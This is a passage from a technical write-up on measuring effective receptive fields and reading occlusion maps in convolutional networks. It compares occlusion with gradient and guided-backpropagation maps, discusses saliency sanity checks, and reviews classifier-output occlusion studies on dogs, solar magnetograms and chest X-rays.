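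Growth between layers is a fairer test because it depends less on this choice. From pool2 to pool5, the measured width grows 1.9-fold, the calculated width 2.1-fold and the theoretical width 2.9-fold. From pool1 to pool5, the factors are 4.0, 6.5 and 10.3. Path counting therefore explains much of the slow growth, but the measured fields grow even more slowly than the calculated ones.

Part of the remaining difference comes from pool1, where the measured size is 66% larger than the calculated one. Blur from the occluder raises the calculated width only from 11 to 13 pixels, so it explains little of this. The Gaussian also describes pool1 poorly, because pool1 has only two layers beneath its activations. With equal weights, its profile is a staircase 19 pixels wide, so a threshold below a third of the peak would include the whole theoretical field.

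The calculation also treats max pooling as averaging. In any one image, a max-pooling window passes the gradient to only one of its nine positions, the one with the largest activation. If each position has the largest activation equally often, the average over many images spreads as far as it would with average pooling. If the pooling layers added no spread, the half-height width at pool5 would be 60 pixels instead of 70.

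The signs of the weights matter more. The table assumes that all weights are positive. If they were random and the map showed typical absolute gradients, every width would be 41% larger, and the width at pool5 would be 98 pixels. Trained weights are neither all positive nor random, so the close match at pool5 is weak evidence for the table's estimates.

The same calculation helps interpret a recent measurement on a 50-layer ResNet. Lee, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks*, computed σ from gradients for 5,000 photographs, using the central position of the last feature map in each of the four stages. On average, σ grew by a factor of 2.29 from one stage to the next. They compare this factor with the stride of 2 between stages and use it to decide how much to pool the features before matching regions across stages.

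For the version of this network with a theoretical field of 483 pixels, the theoretical width grows by a factor of about 2.5 per stage on average. The variance formula gives about 2.1 if we ignore the skip connections. The measured factor lies between the two, so we can't tell from it whether the effective field grows more slowly than the theoretical one. The sizes in pixels at each stage would be a better test.

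### Networks with larger kernels

By this formula, a few wide kernels give a larger effective field than many narrow ones, because σ grows almost in proportion to kernel width but only with the square root of depth. Assuming equal weights, σ is 3.2 pixels for fifteen layers of 3-wide kernels and 8.9 pixels for a single layer with a 31-wide kernel, although both have a theoretical field of 31 pixels.

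Since 2022, several networks have used kernels of this kind. RepLKNet has kernels up to 31 positions wide, and SLaK combines long, thin kernels to cover 51. But a wider effective field doesn't guarantee better results. Wang and Xi (2025) argue in *UniConvNet* that influence should fall off smoothly from the centre, roughly as a Gaussian, and that this matters more than the size of the field. They averaged gradient maps over 1,000 images for each of several networks and found that very wide kernels often disrupted the smooth fall-off. MogaNet-S and ConvNeXt-T have fields of similar size, but MogaNet-S has a smoother fall-off near the centre and is more accurate on ImageNet (83.4% against 82.1%).

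This comparison is weak evidence, because the two networks differ in many other ways and Wang and Xi judge the fall-off from pictures. Their tests within one design are more informative. Their network with about 15 million weights was 82.7% accurate with kernels 7, 9 and 11 wide, but 81.8% with kernels 27, 29 and 31 wide. In a smaller network, widening only the last of the three kernels to 29 lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.9%. The cause is still uncertain, because the networks have similar numbers of weights, so those with wider kernels have fewer weights elsewhere.

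Wide kernels also show that concentration can be learned. In *WBMM*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divide each feature map into windows and let every position in a window draw on all the others. Within one such layer, each position has exactly one path to each output, so path counting does not predict that nearby positions will matter more. Training did not explicitly favour nearby positions either, yet the trained weights shrank by more than 90% on average within a distance of 2 positions.

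This is why a figure such as the "7.8× larger" receptive field of Song and colleagues needs careful interpretation. It is a theoretical size that compares the 14 × 14 = 196 positions in a window with the 25 positions under a 5 × 5 kernel. It therefore counts every position that can affect an output in one layer, whether or not the effect is noticeable.

Song and colleagues also compared kernels in otherwise identical networks. Replacing 13-wide kernels with SLaK-style kernels up to 51 wide left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, at 83.2% against 83.1%. The mean intersection over union across classes fell from 48.3% to 47.2% when the networks had to label every pixel of a scene, a task where wider context might be expected to help.

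### When a larger theoretical field goes unused

In *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation*, dos Santos Silva and Comin (2026) tested directly whether networks trained on blood-vessel images use the extra area that a larger receptive field gives them. They built 160 versions of a U-Net, a network that labels each pixel of an image, varying the dilation, the pooling and the kernel widths, which ranged from 1 to 7. They trained each version three times on microscope images of the mouse cortex and three times on photographs of the human retina. They then used gradients to measure the effective receptive field at 100 random output pixels in each image set.

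Wider kernels enlarged the effective field at first, but the growth levelled off at an average kernel width of about 3. The field rarely exceeded about 20 pixels. The theoretical field kept growing, so the networks used a shrinking share of it. Segmentation quality levelled off at about the same kernel width. Changing the dilation had no clear effect on the size of the effective field.

Path counting doesn't predict this levelling-off. In a deep stack with a stride of 1, replacing all 3-wide kernels with 7-wide ones should make σ about 2.4 times as large and lower the used share by only about 18%. The levelling-off must therefore come largely from the trained weights. A plausible explanation is that training adjusts the field to suit the task. In the CamVid network, the initial field may have been too small for street scenes, so it grew. For thin blood vessels, nearby pixels may contain almost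 everything the network can use.

dos Santos Silva and Comin checked this by cutting the images into separate square patches and training the standard version of the network on those. For the microscope images, quality stopped improving once the patches were 32 pixels wide, which fits an effective field of about 20 pixels. For the retina, quality kept improving with larger patches. They suggest that the retina's overall layout, such as the position of the optic disc, helps the network, though they haven't tested this. If so, pixels well outside the effective field still contribute to the result. Their individual gradients may be too small to pass a threshold, but there are a great many of them.

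## Checking an occlusion map against gradients and simple stimuli

The occluder, the alignment or the choice of images can cause errors in an occlusion map that often can't be seen in the map itself. A second map of the same unit, made differently, can expose some of them. Using gradients to make this map takes the least computation. A gradient and an occluder measure different things, so some disagreement between the two maps is normal. Agreement can also be weaker evidence that the occlusion map is correct than it seems.

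### A small change and a large one

A gradient gives the response to an infinitesimal change in a pixel, whereas an occluder makes a large change to many pixels at once. For example, a unit might have the activation ReLU(2*A* − 3*B*), where *A* and *B* are the values of two patches and grey has the value 0. The table shows the effect of covering *B* with a grey occluder. As before, a fall in activation counts as positive.

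| *A* | *B* | Activation | Gradient at *B* | Activation with *B* covered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −3 | 2 | −0.6 |

When *B* is 1, the input to the ReLU is −1. A slight change in *B* leaves the activation at zero, so the gradient is zero, but covering *B* removes the suppression and raises the activation to 2. When *B* is 0, the gradient is nonzero, but the occluder changes nothing because the patch is already grey. When *B* is 0.2, the two measures agree, since the change equals the gradient times the difference between the original value and the fill.

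This last relation holds for whole networks too, within limits. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, write the output of a ReLU network as a piecewise linear function of its pixels. As long as the occluder doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, or change which value a pooling window passes on, it follows that:

*D*(*q*) = sum of gradient × (original value − fill) over the pixels under the occluder

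Unlike a gradient map, an occlusion map gives more weight to patches that differ strongly from the fill. Positive and negative contributions from pixels under the same occluder can also cancel. A noise fill differs from almost any background, including a blank one, so the absolute changes in response it produces should resemble a map of gradient sizes more closely than those produced by a grey fill.

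The zero-gradient case can't apply to the mapped unit in its top images, because its activation is high in them, but it can easily apply to units in lower layers. Suppose the unit in the table has activation *h*, and a unit above it has activation ReLU(10 − 4*h*). With *A* and *B* both at 1, *h* is 0 and the upper activation is 10. Covering *B* raises *h* to 2 and lowers the upper activation to 2. The occlusion map therefore shows a large effect at *B*, where the gradient map shows none.

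### Making a gradient map

To compare a gradient map with an occlusion map of the same unit, it is best to use the same top images and the same positions on the feature map:

1. Run an image forward. Set the gradient to 1 for the unit at its position of maximum activation, and to 0 everywhere else in the layer.
2. Backpropagate to the pixels and average the result over the three colour channels.
3. Set negative values to zero, separately for each image.
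4. Recentre and average the maps in the same way as occlusion maps.

Steps 2 and 3 follow Kim and colleagues. They wanted the receptive field of a whole layer, so they averaged all its channels at the central position of the last feature map, which made recentring unnecessary. They recommend processing one image at a time, so that each image's gradient is rectified before the gradients are summed.

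Both steps can remove part of a unit's field. If raising the red value of a pixel increases the activation and raising the green value lowers it by the same amount, the colour average is zero, although the unit is highly sensitive to that pixel. Many first-layer kernels in AlexNet respond to such colour contrasts. Rectification causes a similar loss for edges. A unit that responds to a light area beside a dark one has positive gradients on the light side and negative gradients on the dark side. Both sides contribute to its response, but the rectified map shows only the light side. To measure the extent of a field, it seems safer to take the absolute value of the gradient for each colour before averaging.

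Another method, used in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022), averages a unit's gradient over 200 white-noise images, then normalises and smooths the result. It doesn't require finding the images that activate the unit most. However, noise may hardly activate a deep unit, and the network's ReLUs may block different paths than they do for photographs.

Kim and colleagues applied their method to nine ResNets and close variants, using bird photographs as input. A Gaussian explained between 79% and 95% of the variation in the maps. The theoretical field grew from 427 pixels wide in their version of the 50-layer ResNet to 1,451 in the 152-layer one, but the fitted σ was about 64 pixels in the 50-layer network and 60 in the 152-layer one. The measured field therefore stopped growing with depth, whereas path counting predicts growth with the square root of depth.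 Image size doesn't fully explain this, because a 34-layer ResNet had a larger σ of about 97 pixels.

The maps also contained a fine checkerboard, which Kim and colleagues trace to kernels of odd width that move 2 positions at a time. With a 3-wide kernel, every second position lies in two neighbouring windows and the others in only one, so strongly and weakly connected pixels alternate. To remove the pattern, they made the width of each such kernel even by adding a row and a column of zeros, then trained the network further. The change lowered accuracy on a set of object photographs by about 1 percentage point. In another test, networks with the wider kernels took 13 to 18 fewer epochs (passes through the training data) to learn to tell tiny black squares from red ones. The pattern is therefore a real property of these networks rather than an error in the gradient.

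An 11-pixel occluder covers pixels with strong and weak gradients together, so an occlusion map won't show the checkerboard seen in the gradient map. Averaging the gradient map over a window the size of the occluder before comparing the two maps removes most of the difference.

### Fu's comparison with guided backpropagation

The most detailed comparison of gradient and occlusion maps for hidden units is in Fu's master's thesis. Fu ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, VGG16 (which has 13 convolutional layers with small kernels) and ResNet18. He took at most one patch per photograph and kept the 100 patches that gave each unit its highest responses and the 100 that gave the lowest.

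His main reference maps came from *guided backpropagation*, which changes how gradients pass through ReLUs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses the plain gradient, which passes back through a ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. The deconvolutional network, an earlier visualisation method, lets a value through only where the value arriving from the layer above is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both conditions. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives the three rules as formulas, and the following table applies them to example values.

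| Input to the ReLU in the forward pass | Value arriving from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −2 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues compute the plain gradient and remove negative values only once, at the pixels. Guided backpropagation removes them at every ReLU, so it no longer computes the derivative of the activation. Its pictures are much cleaner, but Fu warns that they may make the field look too small.

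For each patch, Fu averaged the result over the colour channels and took absolute values. He then averaged over the 100 highest-response patches to get an excitatory map, and over the 100 lowest to get a suppressive one. In AlexNet, the maps for conv1 and conv2 had distinctive shapes, but most of those for conv3 to conv5 were smooth bumps in the middle of the theoretical receptive field. He was surprised that so many units had nearly the same map, and checked the maps with occlusion because it doesn't use gradients.

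Because Fu's occlusion maps record absolute changes, he compared them with the sum of the excitatory and suppressive maps from guided backpropagation. The two correlated almost perfectly, so he concluded that his reference maps were reliable.

### What a high correlation leaves open

The Pearson correlation, which Fu used to compare the two maps pixel by pixel, can be misleading. It ranges from −1 to 1. Most of a typical map is close to zero, so two maps that are both dark around the edges correlate positively even if their bright parts differ. Fu shows a conv3 unit for which he would have expected a negative correlation and got a positive one. Leaving out pixels below 0.1 didn't solve the problem. The share of near-zero pixels in AlexNet rises sharply at conv3, so the deep layers are the most affected.

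Correlation is also a poor test of whether two maps agree in size. Suppose two methods give centred Gaussian maps in conv5's 163-pixel field, one with σ = 20 pixels and the other with σ = 30. The second field has more than twice the area of the first, but the correlation is 0.93. If the second σ is 24, the correlation is about 0.98. Thresholding each map at half its peak gives an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.44 for the first pair and 0.69 for the second. Fu used the IoU elsewhere in the thesis, partly for this reason, but he judged the agreement between occlusion and guided backpropagation by correlation.

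If most maps in a deep layer such as conv4 are bumps in the same place, the occlusion map of unit 10 will correlate strongly with the guided backpropagation map of unit 50. The correlation between maps of different units in the same layer is a useful baseline. If this baseline is almost as high as the correlation between two maps of the same unit, the comparison confirms the typical shape of the layer's fields but provides little evidence about individual units. Subtracting the layer's average map from each map before correlating them would make the test stricter.

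### Guided backpropagation in networks with random weights

Using guided backpropagation as the reference raises a separate concern. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random ones, block by block from the output down to the image, and made new maps at each stage. The plain gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps didn't, even when every weight was random. Smaller networks gave the same result.

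In their second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. The maps from guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but still marked plausible parts of the picture. For two other gradient methods, the result depended on how they compared the maps. After they randomised the top layers, the rank correlation of the signed maps fell to about zero, while that of the absolute maps stayed high. So taking absolute values can hide the effect of training, and Fu's maps contain only absolute values.

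Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain the result mathematically. In a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough kernels, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whereas the plain gradient is random noise. Because each kernel covers only a small patch, about 1,000 kernels of size 3 × 3 are enough to keep the error below 0.1 on colour images. They extend the argument to deeper random networks. In a trained VGG16, they found that the guided backpropagation image hardly changed when they switched output class.

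Nie and colleagues analyse class outputs, but their argument may also apply to hidden units. If guided backpropagation partly reproduces each photograph, with more weight where more paths lead to the unit, then averaging over 100 different photographs removes the image detail and leaves the density of paths. That density is a smooth bump in the middle of the field, which is what Fu found from conv3 onwards. Untrained networks might produce much the same maps, though Fu didn't test this.

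In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that Adebayo and colleagues' result against guided backpropagation is partly due to the tasks they used. Most ImageNet photographs show one object near the centre. A map that marks this object is correct for the trained network, but the map for a random network may mark it too, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the weights.

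Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks with a known answer. In one, each image combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on this task until it was about 77% accurate. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient then marked the relevant photograph, whereas in a random network and in one without fine-tuning they marked both photographs. This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training, at least in their example images. It doesn't show that the method responds as much as it should, and they conclude that a method can pass this kind of test too easily.

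The plain gradient has performed better. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation with eight methods, and every method that left the gradient unmodified was sensitive to the weights.

Every value in an occlusion map comes from running the actual network, so occlusion doesn't share the weakness of guided backpropagation. The agreement between the two methods in Fu's thesis is therefore decent evidence that deep AlexNet units have centred, roughly Gaussian fields, but much weaker evidence that either method correctly measures how those units differ.

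### Stronger tests

The simplest improvement is to replace guided backpropagation with the plain gradient, use the IoU as well as the correlation, and include the baseline of mismatched units. The improved comparison would still use two estimates whose errors may be related, since both depend on the same top images and recentring.

Editing a hidden unit's weights is an easy way to create a stricter test with a known answer. In AlexNet, for example, zeroing the left column of a conv3 unit's 3 × 3 kernel in every channel narrows the region that can affect the unit from 99 to 83 pixels and moves its centre 8 pixels to the right. If the program still recentres on the original field, the 16 columns at the left edge of the map must be blank, except where blur extends half an occluder's width into the strip from its inner border. If the blank strip is missing or on the wrong side, the map is misaligned,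 an error that comparing two maps with central peaks could miss.

One can also test the measured region directly by covering the rest of the theoretical field. If the activation for new photographs stays near its original value, the region contains most of what activates the unit. If it drops by half, either the region is too small or the fill suppresses the unit, and repeating the test with a different fill can help distinguish the two.

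### Mapping with bars

Physiologists can't backpropagate through a brain, so they usually locate a receptive field with simple stimuli such as spots and bars. Fu mainly asked whether these stimuli can locate the receptive fields of network units, where other methods can provide a reference map.

He showed each unit 33,984 black or white bars on a background of the opposite colour. The bars had four lengths, from 3/32 to 24/32 of the theoretical field's width, three aspect ratios and eight orientations, and their positions covered the whole field. To make a map, he kept the bars that drew a response above half that of the unit's best bar, made them all white, weighted each by its response and added them up. A typical map contained hundreds of bars. Each bar counts over its full length, even if only one end of it excited the unit, so the map can make the field look too large.

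In AlexNet, the average IoU between the maps from bars and from guided backpropagation peaked at conv2 and then fell with depth. It also fell with depth in VGG16 but showed no clear trend in ResNet18. The correlation between the same maps showed no trend in AlexNet, so correlation alone would not have revealed the decline in agreement.

To compare locations, Fu fitted a Gaussian to each map and kept the units for which both fits were good, which left 151 of 192 for the excitatory maps at conv2. The horizontal centres correlated at 0.81 for the excitatory maps and 0.56 for the suppressive ones. These correlations also support the reference maps at conv2, since path counting alone would put every field in the middle.

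The correlation between centres fell quickly after conv2. Part of this drop is expected, because the reference centres in deeper layers hardly vary, and a correlation needs variation in both quantities. But the centres from the bar maps also scattered widely around the middle, so the bar maps misplaced many fields. The average distance in pixels between the two centres would separate these effects better.

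The likely reason is that bars barely activate deep units. Fu divided the response to each unit's best bar by its average response to its ten best photographs, and in AlexNet the ratio was mostly below 0.5. No unit responded more strongly to any bar than to its best photograph, and many had no positive response to bars. The comparison favours photographs somewhat, because a conv5 unit's best photographs come from about 8.5 million patches (169 positions in each of 50,000 images), but that can hardly explain why many units had no positive response to any bar.

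A weak response to bars makes the map misleading as well as faint. Suppose a unit has an activation of 40 for its best photographs and 4 for its best bar. A threshold of half the best bar response keeps every bar with an activation above 2, so the map shows where a bar produces 5% to 10% of the unit's response to its best photographs. Those places may have little to do with the features that normally drive the unit.

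Fu also tried 135,936 bars in eight colours on a grey background, which improved the maps of some units considerably. For example, one conv3 unit responds most strongly to a magenta spot near the middle of its field. The coloured bars located its field correctly, whereas black and white bars had placed it on the right. On average, though, the overlap still declined with depth in AlexNet and VGG16. A set of 113,280 striped patches did no better, because each patch was so large that the maps filled up with overlapping circles.

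Fu concludes that many deep units need a combination of texture, colour and shape. A bar supplies only a small part of that combination, and because of the ReLU, that part may produce no response. An occluder is just as simple, but it leaves the rest of the photograph in place, so the unit is already active and the effect of losing a part is visible. A poor match with a bar map is therefore no reason to distrust an occlusion map for deep layers, though at conv2 it would be a reason to look for a mistake.

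### Checks for a finished map

Four checks need no second method and catch many of the common errors:

- **Another fill.** If part of the field appears with noise but not with grey, or the reverse, it may come from the occluder.
- **Split images.** Make one map from the top images with odd ranks and another from those with even ranks, so that both sets have similar activations. If the widths or centres differ clearly, the average needs more images. Agreement doesn't rule out errors that both halves share, such as blur.
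- **An untrained network.** Map units in a network with the same layers and random weights, using that network's own top images. A trained unit whose map falls within the range of the untrained ones may be mapped correctly, but the map is then no evidence that training shaped its field.
- **Outside the theoretical field.** An occluder there must not change the activation. If it does, the program is probably reading the wrong position or using the wrong centre, or the network is still in training mode, where dropout adds random changes and batch normalisation lets the images in a batch affect one another.

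## Occlusion maps of a classifier's output

Researchers used occlusion to study a classifier's output before they used it to study single units. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square over photographs and recorded how the output changed, to learn whether a classifier finds the object in a photograph or merely uses its surroundings. The resulting *occlusion sensitivity map* gives the change in the classifier's output at each occluder position. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the procedure of Zhou and colleagues as an extension of this one, with random pixels in place of the grey. Zhou and colleagues also recorded the response of a single unit instead of the classifier's output, and this difference matters more for how to read the map.

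### Three photographs and a grey square

Zeiler and Fergus used a modified AlexNet with an input of 224 × 224 pixels. For each position of the square, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable class. They also recorded the total activation of the layer-5 feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They don't give the size of the square or the distance between its positions.

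| Correct class | What excites the strongest layer-5 feature map | Where covering lowers the correct class's probability | Other classes that win at some positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | The dog's face | The dog's face | Tennis ball, keeshond, Pekinese |
| Car wheel | Text on the car | The wheel | Racer, cab, police van |
| Afghan hound | Faces | The dog | Nine, including ice lolly, mortarboard and neck brace |

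In the first photograph, the network's prediction changes to "tennis ball" when the square hides the dog's face but not the ball. In the other two, the output depends on a different region from the one that activates the strongest feature map. Zeiler and Fergus explain that this happens for the hound because the classifier uses many feature maps. A strongly active unit may therefore have little influence on the output.

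Thoma (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, takes the confusion of the hound with an ice lolly as a sign that the network needs further investigation. The confusion may be less alarming than it looks, because the probability scale for this photograph only goes up to about 0.25. At such low probabilities, a small change anywhere can put another class ahead. A map of the most probable class doesn't show how narrow the lead was, so it is best read alongside the probabilities.

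The layer-5 maps record the summed activity over all positions of the feature map, so they are not receptive fields. Zeiler and Fergus had used a deconvolutional network to make pictures of what excites each feature map, and they used the sums to check those pictures. The summed activity fell strongly when the square covered the region that appeared in the picture, which supports the pictures for these three examples.

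### The same part covered in five dogs

A further experiment tested whether the network treats the same part of different dogs in a similar way. Zeiler and Fergus picked five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each, such as the left eye. For photograph *i*, they subtracted the layer's activations with the part covered from those for the original:

ε*ᵢ* = *x*ᵢ − *x̃*ᵢ

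They then kept only the signs of these differences and, for every pair of dogs, counted the entries where the signs differed. A low total means that covering the part raises and lowers mostly the same activations in every dog.

| Covered part | Disagreement at layer 5 | Disagreement at layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
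| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, the eyes and the nose give lower values than random parts of the dog. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network establishes some correspondence between parts, although nothing in its design requires this. At layer 7, the difference almost disappears. They suggest that the upper layers may be distinguishing between breeds.

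The position of the covered area could also explain the difference at layer 5. In photographs of dogs facing the camera, the left eye tends to be in about the same place. Activations at layer 5 still have positions, so covering the same place in two photographs changes activations at the same positions, whatever the square hides. If the random patches lay in different places in each photograph, the changes they caused would be less consistent for this reason alone. Layer 7 is fully connected and has no positions, so the difference should disappear there under this explanation too. Covering the same arbitrary place in all five photographs would be a better control. The sample is also small, and for the nose the difference from random parts is less than twice either spread. Zeiler and Fergus left the experiment out of the version they published at the ECCV conference in 2014.

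### From one unit to the whole answer

Mapping the output needs fewer steps than mapping a unit, but the result has a different meaning.

| | Map of a hidden unit | Map of a classifier's output |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded value | Activation at one fixed position | Score or probability of one class |
| Theoretical field | A square, such as 195 pixels wide at pool5 | The whole image |
| Images | The unit's top images | Any image whose classification needs explaining |
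| Alignment | Shift to the centre of the unit's field | None |
| Result | A region relative to the unit's position | A region of one photograph |

Every pixel can affect the output, so there are no occluder positions to skip and no blank area outside the receptive field that would reveal a programming error. Ideally, there would be as many positions as pixels, as Fleuret notes in the lecture *Visualizing the processing in the input*, but in practice people use far fewer. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* moves a grey patch 28 pixels wide in steps of 14 pixels over images 224 pixels wide. This produces 15 × 15 = 225 occluded copies per image, compared with 5,329 at the 2014 settings.

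A classifier's output has no position on a feature map on which to recentre its occlusion maps, so each map applies only to its own photograph. Averaging the maps of many dog photographs would mostly show where photographers place dogs. Averaging makes more sense when the images share a layout. For example, *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* occludes brain scans with cubes of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and averages the maps of 100 people voxel by voxel. This works only to the extent that each voxel corresponds to the same part of the brain in everyone.

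Some researchers recentre output maps before averaging them. *Mapping the Conformational Landscape of DNA Minicircles Through Atomic Force Microscopy* slides a patch of 24 × 24 pixels over images of small DNA rings. It then shifts each map so that the weighted centre of its highest 5% of values lies at the origin, and averages up to 30 maps per class. The shift is calculated from the map itself, not from the network's geometry as it is for a unit map, so maps that each have one peak in a random place would also average to a sharp central peak. If a class depends on both ends of a rod, the weighted centre falls between them, where the map may be close to zero.

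### Scores and probabilities

Most classifiers that choose one class from several first compute a score *s* for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

*p*(*c*) = exp(*s*(*c*)) / sum of exp(*s*(*k*)) over all classes *k*

The denominator contains the scores of all the classes, so the probability of "dog" can change even when the score for "dog" doesn't. The next table gives invented scores from a two-class classifier for a photograph of a dog with a ball.

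| Covered patch | Score for dog | Score for ball | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| The dog's face | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Fur that counts against "ball" | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Lawn that supports both classes | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| The ball | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |

Covering either the face or the fur lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.50. A probability map would give both patches the same value, although the score for "dog" stays at 4 when the fur is covered. Covering the lawn lowers the score for "dog" by 2, but a probability map would be blank there because the score for "ball" also falls by 2.

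With more classes, a small change in the scores changes the probability of class *c* by about:

Δ*p*(*c*) ≈ *p*(*c*) × (Δ*s*(*c*) − average Δ*s*)

The average weights each class by its probability, so the most probable competing classes count most. In ImageNet these are often similar breeds or vehicles, so much of a probability map may reflect what separates a Pomeranian from a keeshond rather than what makes the animal look like a dog.

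The occluder can also add evidence for another class. In an example from MathWorks, a grey square of 71 × 71 pixels changed a network's answer to "notebook". The square may have hidden something important, or it may itself have looked like a notebook. The scores would help to tell which. If the original class kept its score while "notebook" gained, the square added evidence instead of removing it.

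Probabilities also make maps of different images hard to compare. In the two-class case, suppose that covering a patch lowers the correct class's score by 2 points. If that score was 1 point above the other class's, the correct class's probability falls by 0.46. If it was 10 points above, the probability falls by only 0.0003. The map of a very confident classification can therefore be almost flat even when the network relies heavily on the object.

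Rescaling hides this problem. *Deep Learning–Guided Retinal Vascular Morphometric Quantification in Cerebral Autosomal Dominant Arteriopathy* slides a 15 × 15 pixel window over images of mouse retinas, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, and averages the maps from five networks. It then measures the blood vessels within the top 10% of each map. Every map has a top 10%, even if no patch in the image changed the probability noticeably, so reporting the largest change in each image before rescaling would help.

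The right quantity depends on the purpose. The score shows whether a region contributes to one class's output, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* computes gradients of this value. The probability shows whether the region affects the choice between classes. A forward pass gives all the scores, so one can store them and compute the probabilities later without running the network again. The scores can't be recovered from the probabilities, which determine only the differences between scores. Some networks have a separate yes-or-no output for each class. In these networks, raising one class's probability doesn't require lowering another's, but each probability still hardly changes when it is very close to 0 or 1.

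### Dependence on a region and representation of an object

From their three photographs, Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network localises objects and doesn't just use the broad scene. The probability drops when the square covers the object, which is fairly good evidence, at least in these examples, that the network uses more than the scene. The claim that it localises objects needs more care, because an occlusion map can show that the score depends on what lies in a region, given the rest of the photograph and the chosen fill, but not that the network represents a dog there. The score might depend on the texture of the fur or on one eye, and neither requires anything in the network that corresponds to a whole dog.

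Thoma gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes sled dogs from Chihuahuas by checking for snow. An occlusion map could reveal this, because covering the snow would lower the score for "sled dog". The map would correctly show what the score depends on, but it would not show that the network represents a sled dog in the snowy region. Inferring that the network represents the object is just as unfounded when the marked region contains the object, though it is more tempting.

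Showing that a unit detects dogs' faces requires evidence about that unit from many photographs, which the unit-level procedure provides. A blank region in an occlusion map doesn't show that the network ignores that part of the image, because other parts may supply the same information.

### Magnetic fields on the Sun

An example from solar physics shows how the settings affect what a map can reveal. In *Application and interpretation of deep learning for identifying pre-emergence magnetic-field patterns*, Dhuri, Hanasoge and colleagues (2020) trained a network on magnetograms, which are maps of the magnetic field at the Sun's surface, to recognise where an active region, such as a group of sunspots, was about to emerge. About three hours before emergence, the network's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 85 percentage points.

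The magnetograms are 85 pixels wide, and the mask covers 25 × 25 pixels, or about 9% of the area. Dhuri and colleagues chose this size so that covering a patch would change the output significantly. At 1,400 kilometres per pixel, the mask is 35,000 kilometres wide. In a separate test with artificial fields of 100 gauss, the output was highest for a pair of opposite poles with a radius of about 15,000 kilometres. The mask can hide most or all of such a pattern, so the map can show where the pattern is but gives little indication of which part affects the output.

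For each mask position, they subtract the network's prediction with the mask from its prediction without it. They keep the sign, so negative values mark regions that count against an emergence. They describe both predictions as class labels. If these are the final labels, 0 or 1, rather than the network's output between 0 and 1, the difference is nonzero only where the mask changes the label.

Dhuri and colleagues write each difference into all the pixels under the mask, which can shift the map as well as blur it. Suppose a program moves the mask in small steps from the top left to the bottom right, and each new value overwrites the old one. Away from the borders, each pixel then keeps the value from the last mask that covered it, whose centre is about 12 pixels further right and 12 further down, so the whole map shifts towards the top left. Dhuri and colleagues also average the maps of overlapping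 magnetograms, but this wouldn't remove the shift, because it is the same in every map.

They visually inspected ten regions within four larger areas of the Sun. The maps marked five of the regions as positive, but according to the survey behind the data, an active region emerged in only two of those five. Two of the other three contained small pairs of opposite poles like those that precede an emergence. In those two cases, the maps correctly show what led the network to its answer, although the answer was wrong.

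### A numerical check on chest X-rays

In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) uses occlusion to test other kinds of map by covering patches of an X-ray, recording how the classifier's score changes, and correlating these changes with the map. Qiu also measures how well each map overlaps with 984 boxes that radiologists drew around findings in a public dataset.

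Two of the tested methods, class activation mapping and its gradient-weighted variant, combine the classifier's last feature maps into a map for one class. The third, Qiu's own PACE, multiplies a class map by a second map that shows how unusual each patch is compared with other X-rays. A separate network, trained without the diagnoses, produces this second map.

In an exploratory analysis, PACE improved the overlap with the radiologists' boxes but agreed least with the occlusion maps. This is unsurprising because the separate network does not affect the classifier's score. A map can therefore mark the right place without showing what the classifier depends on.

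Overlap with the boxes is also a weak test because a predicted box can score well even after it is moved. Qiu kept the size of each predicted box but moved it elsewhere, for example to the centre of the image. One such control scored 100% for enlarged hearts, since the heart is always in much the same place. On this dataset, class activation mapping and its variant beat the controls on only two to four of seven findings. Using overlap with an object to support an occlusion map requires the same control.

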